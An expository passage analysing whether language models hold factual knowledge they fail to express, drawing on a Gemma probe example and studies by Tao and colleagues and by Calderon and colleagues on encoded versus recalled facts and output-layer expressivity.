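Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts at the Volvo B58 question, although the probe ranked that answer first. The scores show that this is a less extreme case of hidden knowledge than it looks.

The length-adjusted score is the answer's probability to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. "BMW" has a probability of 0.761 and an adjusted score of 0.873, which is about the square root of 0.761, so it counts as two tokens, presumably the name and a marker that ends the answer. "Volvo" also counts as two, and "BMW Group" as three. The adjusted score of "Volvo Buses" is 0.001. If it also has three tokens, its probability is around one in a billion, and a million samples would almost certainly not have included it.

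Most of the improbability of "Volvo Buses" arises after the first word. Gemma gave "Volvo" as a complete answer a probability of 1.2%, so the first token of both correct answers was at least that likely. After "Volvo", the probability of continuing with "Buses" and then stopping was at most a few in ten million. "Volvo Buses" is missing mostly because Gemma was much more likely to give the shorter name, which the judge also accepts as correct.

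The model erred by making "BMW" about 63 times as likely as "Volvo". Reversing that preference would take a change of a little over 4 in the logit margin between the two names. If their rows in W have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, moving the hidden state by about 3 is enough, ignoring Gemma's cap on the logits. A normalized state with 3,584 entries has a length of about 60, so the required change is around 5% of its length. The model could therefore easily express the right answer, which did appear in the samples. It is unclear whether the hidden state at the end of the question contained anything that favoured that answer.

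The probe's success is also not clear-cut, despite its perfect K. Its highest score was 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every candidate, including both right answers. "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group". Both right answers, but none of the wrong ones, repeat a word from the question, and one example can't show whether the probe used the fact about the bus or the repeated word.

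In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a larger sample to look for right answers ranked just below the top one. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives "Olympia" a high probability. On questions from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B's top-ranked token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and one of its top five tokens did so 57.9% of the time.

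These figures are inflated because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. With the top 100 tokens, the match rate was 90.5% for the most popular subjects and 87.1% for the least popular, while the same model's accuracy with greedy decoding fell by almost half, from 9.8% to 5.1%. Because the match rate varies so little with popularity, it probably includes many accidental matches.

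A decoding experiment in the same study is more convincing. The prompt allowed the models to answer "unsure", and Tao and colleagues removed the tokens for that reply during decoding. On the most popular subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B. The output layer and the hidden states at the start of the answer were unchanged, so for the newly correct answers, the right answer was the model's best guess once it could not decline. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but W did not prevent the models from producing any of them.

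### Facts that a model recalls only in some contexts

Calderon and colleagues measured unexpressed facts without a probe. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested 13 models, including closed ones whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

In the test for whether a model encodes this fact, the model receives the article's text up to the name of the club and continues it. In a second version, a question about the venue replaces the unfinished sentence. The model generates eight responses to each version, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version are correct.

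The recall test consists of four questions, asked without the article. Two are different wordings of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the club. The model has to answer each of the four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

The encoding test requires the model to produce the answer itself, whereas a probe judges a candidate that someone else supplies and can succeed even if the model would never produce that candidate. The test also uses no trained classifier that could have supplied the knowledge. The article's text could still contain clues, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from it.

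In an August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could "think" by writing out intermediate steps before answering, they failed on 11–12%. GPT-5, for example, recalled 61.6% of the facts directly and another 21.5% only with thinking. It encoded a further 12.2% but did not recall them either way.

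Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to encode 99% of the facts and recall only 66%. The actual inflation is smaller, because real results are not independent and the study found no significant effect of wording. The direction of the question does matter, though. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 failed about 17% on the direct questions, 26% on the reverse questions, and about 35% when it had to get both right.

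Even the lower figure is a substantial failure of recall, and an expressivity limit doesn't explain it well. A fact counts as encoded only if the model has already produced the answer through W, so for each of these facts at least one hidden state makes W rank the right tokens first. An expressivity failure would mean that no such state exists. The earlier layers produce such a state after the article's text but not after the question alone.

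This argument covers only direct questions, because the answer to a reverse question is the subject of the article, which the encoding test never requires the model to produce. The comparison of results with and without thinking covers both kinds of question. On the facts that GPT-5 encoded, thinking raised its success from 74% to 93% on reverse questions and from 83% to 95% on direct questions. Thinking changes the text before the answer, and therefore the hidden state that W receives, but the output layer stays the same.

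In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it did not encode. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, rather than deduce ones it hasn't. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

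Badly trained rows of W are a more serious alternative explanation, especially for rare names, whose rows get few useful updates. Recall was much worse for rare facts. GPT-5 encoded 90.7% of the facts from little-read articles and 98.4% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 52.9% of those from little-read articles and 77.8% of those from popular ones. Yet the rows for these rare answers worked well enough in the encoding test. A poor row might still keep the model from producing an answer that the hidden state favours only weakly, so poor rows could contribute to the problem but are unlikely to be the main cause.

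The results on the reverse questions suggest why a model might recognise an answer that it can't produce. GPT-5 did worse on these than on direct questions when it had to supply the answer, but better when it could choose from a list (90.7% against 86.0%). The model may store a link that is easier to follow from Oasis to the club than from the club to Oasis. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from there. A probe that reads the model's state after a candidate answer has the same advantage.

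Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. This is plausible for the questions about spouses and manufacturers too, but the 13 models they tested did not include Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma 2. Smaller models also fail more often because they lack the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

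One trend in the Gemma 3 family fits the expressivity claim. Even with thinking, the smallest model failed to recall nearly nine in ten of the facts it encoded, while the largest failed to recall about four in ten. The larger models have wider output layers, but they also have more layers and far more parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

None of these experiments measures the hidden state at the end of a bare question, so a direction error at W remains possible. That state might already favour the right name along a direction that W maps poorly to logits, and a longer context might move it to a direction that W maps better. A probe could test this by scoring h at the end of the question against a fixed vector for each candidate name. If the probe ranked the names better than the model's first-token logits do, the fault would lie in how W maps h to logits. If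 it did no better, the earlier layers had probably not retrieved the answer by then.
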